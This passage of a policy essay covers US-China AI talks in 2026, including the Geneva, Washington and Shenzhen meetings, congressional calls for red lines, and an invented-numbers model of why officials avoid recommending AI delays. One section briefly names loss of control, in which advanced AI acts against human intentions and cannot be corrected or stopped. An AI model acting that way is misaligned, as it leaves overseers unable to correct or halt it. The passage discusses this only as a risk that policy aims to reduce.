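The Biden administration held the first official talks on AI with China in Geneva in 2024, but they achieved little. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted Washington to lift its export controls. Trump raised AI with Xi in Beijing in May 2026. Asked on the flight home what kind of guardrails they had discussed, he said, "Standard guardrails that we talk about all the time" (The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi* (2026)). By July the two governments were planning their first meeting on AI under Trump, to be held before Xi's return visit, according to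 the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

Xi came to Washington in late September. The two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for serious incidents, which some compared to the Cold War's red telephone. Bessent had worked on the channel at meetings the weekend before. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other.

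Many politicians wanted more than this. Gregory Meeks and 28 other House Democrats had written to Rubio and Bessent asking for shared "red lines" and a crisis channel with China (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China*, 2026). Seventeen senators supported the talks and asked for technical means of verifying any agreement (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*). They also wanted Trump to consider a mutual pause in developing advanced AI (IANS, *US senators seek AI safety pact with China*, 2026).

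Some on the right supported cooperation too. The Republican senator Steve Daines praised Trump and Xi for working together constructively. In May a commentary in Townhall (2026), a conservative outlet, had recommended a one-sentence statement of shared AI risk and a designated official on each side to coordinate. The writer thought a common threat could sustain cooperation even without trust.

The angriest critics of the summit focused on issues other than the AI talks. In IANS's *Trump-Xi summit triggers US Senate clash* (2026), Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, said that Trump was "giving away the store to China", but his complaint was about trade and rare minerals. Schumer's was about chips. People who did object to the AI talks mostly worried about what Washington might sign. Carnegie opposed any deal that traded chips for Chinese promises on safety. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue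 with China* accepted talks but advised against signing anything, because AI has no countable equivalent of the warship tonnage in older arms treaties. It also argued that the Treasury should not set technical standards for AI safety.

Trump himself sounded like a critic of the talks almost as soon as Xi left. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters on 26 September, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), an Al Jazeera report. A few days later he again rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six American technology companies (The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026)).

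Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump warned there that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The most specific result was an understanding that neither country would let AI launch major military operations without human involvement. More than a week later, neither side had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

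No official seems to have suffered publicly for working on these agreements. Bessent, the official most closely associated with them, went on television the day after the Shenzhen meeting and called the military understanding one of the trip's major achievements. In the same interview, he stressed Trump's "very firm line" on chips and the need for American companies to keep their lead, according to the Reuters report *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026). The Commerce Department had tightened its chip rules three days before the summit. Whether or not the administration planned it, this combination resembles the bargains presidents have struck to get arms treaties through the Senate.

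Bessent's experience shows that an official could negotiate with China about AI in 2026 and boast about it afterwards. It is little evidence of what would happen to someone who proposed a real sacrifice, because Trump wanted the meetings and neither the dialogue nor the incident channel obliges an American company to slow down. Trump also had some of the protection Nixon had. A Democratic president who agreed to a mutual pause would have a much harder time, and so might the junior officials who drafted it. Those officials, whose names the public does not know, are closer to Service's position than Bessent is.

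### Why preventing an accident earns little credit

The limits under discussion are partly meant to reduce the risk of loss of control, in which advanced AI systems act against human intentions and nobody can correct or stop them. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that there was a more than 10 per cent chance of AI killing all humans within a decade. Many analysts think that estimate is far too high. But an official who took even a much smaller risk seriously would have reason to consider delaying some models until researchers had tested them better.

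If an official recommended a delay, everyone could see that the recommendation was his. If a Chinese company then took the lead, his critics could say he had held America back. If the delay prevented an accident, he could never prove that the accident would have happened.

The earlier career model can show how much this matters. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a delay raises the chance of China taking the lead from 10 to 20 per cent and removes a 2 per cent chance of a serious accident, which would certainly end the official's career. As before, he loses 50 points if restraint fails, 5 if firmness fails and 100 if his career ends. If he recommends the delay, his average loss is 0.20 × 50 = 10 points. If he opposes it, his average loss is (0.10 × 5) + (0.02 × 100) = 2.5 points, so he opposes the delay.

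If he received the same 5 points of blame for losing the lead either way, the expected penalty from the delay would be only 0.20 × 5 = 1 point, and he would recommend it. So in this example the extra penalty for appearing soft changes his advice. With that penalty, a delay would be better for his career only if the chance of an accident exceeded 9.5 per cent. He can lose no more than his career, even if an accident hurts millions of people. The worst case that Hubinger describes would not affect the calculation any more than a smaller disaster, because nobody would be left to hold an inquiry.

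This is an inference about incentives, and there is no direct evidence that any official has played down the risk out of fear for his job. Bessent and Trump give other reasons for opposing a slowdown, and they may believe them. "We can't pause," Bessent said on 8 September, "because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, quotes the remark and argues that the administration should at least ask the Chinese. Trump compared warnings about AI to "hoaxes" such as global warming, and said that the people who wanted brakes were trying to stop America's progress while it was "leading China by a lot."

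Together, though, their arguments leave no good time for restraint. In their view, a country that is ahead should not give up its advantage, and one with a determined rival cannot risk stopping. James Thomson's colleagues in the 1960s likewise never found the right moment to let China into the United Nations.

Company leaders have been more willing to support a slowdown publicly. In September Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would slow its development of AI as a precaution, while warning that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. Sam Altman also slowed OpenAI's work and wrote that no amount of competitive pressure "should justify recklessness." ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that he attended the White House dinner for Xi later that month. But neither man depends on a president or a Senate committee for his job.

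Croucher suggests a way to make caution sound less soft. He wants the United States to build faster and guard its chips more closely, then use its larger lead "to buy time for safety." An official could present a delay as an option only the leading country has, much as Marshall Green and Lindsey Grant presented their proposal on travel to China as a worldwide reform. But a government that has rushed to gain six months may be reluctant to give them up.

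### Blame for recklessness

A serious AI accident could reverse these incentives. It would happen on a specific date, which the loss of a technological lead might not, and the company that built the model and the officials who chose not to restrain it would be identifiable as responsible. Hubinger, Amodei and the members of Congress who asked for talks have already given warnings in writing, and Trump is on record promising that the country "is not going to be putting on brakes." The Democrats who will run the investigating committees would have strong reason to quote him.

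Something similar happened after the Challenger space shuttle disaster. In January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch in cold weather. Their managers gave way after NASA objected, and seven astronauts died the next day. A presidential commission uncovered the engineers' warnings and condemned the decision to launch, and several of the managers involved soon left their posts. Yet Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who had warned most insistently, said colleagues shunned him after he testified. He lost his career at the company even though he had been right about the rocket, as Service had been right about the Nationalists.

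Failed toughness in foreign policy also hurts leaders, though often later. Johnson escalated in Vietnam partly to avoid Truman's fate, and by March 1968 the war had damaged him so badly that he gave up running for another term. But officials weighing a choice compare the cases they remember, and American officials have several famous examples of colleagues ruined over China and none of a colleague ruined for letting an AI company move too fast. This too is an inference, and one bad AI accident could change the comparison.

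Blame after an accident would also depend on which country's model caused it. If the model was American, the people who had asked for a delay would look wise. If it was Chinese, some politicians would conclude that the United States should have raced harder to stay ahead, and others that it should have pressed Beijing for stricter limits while the two governments were talking. The first group could then accuse officials who had negotiated with China of trusting Beijing, and the second could accuse them of asking too little of it.
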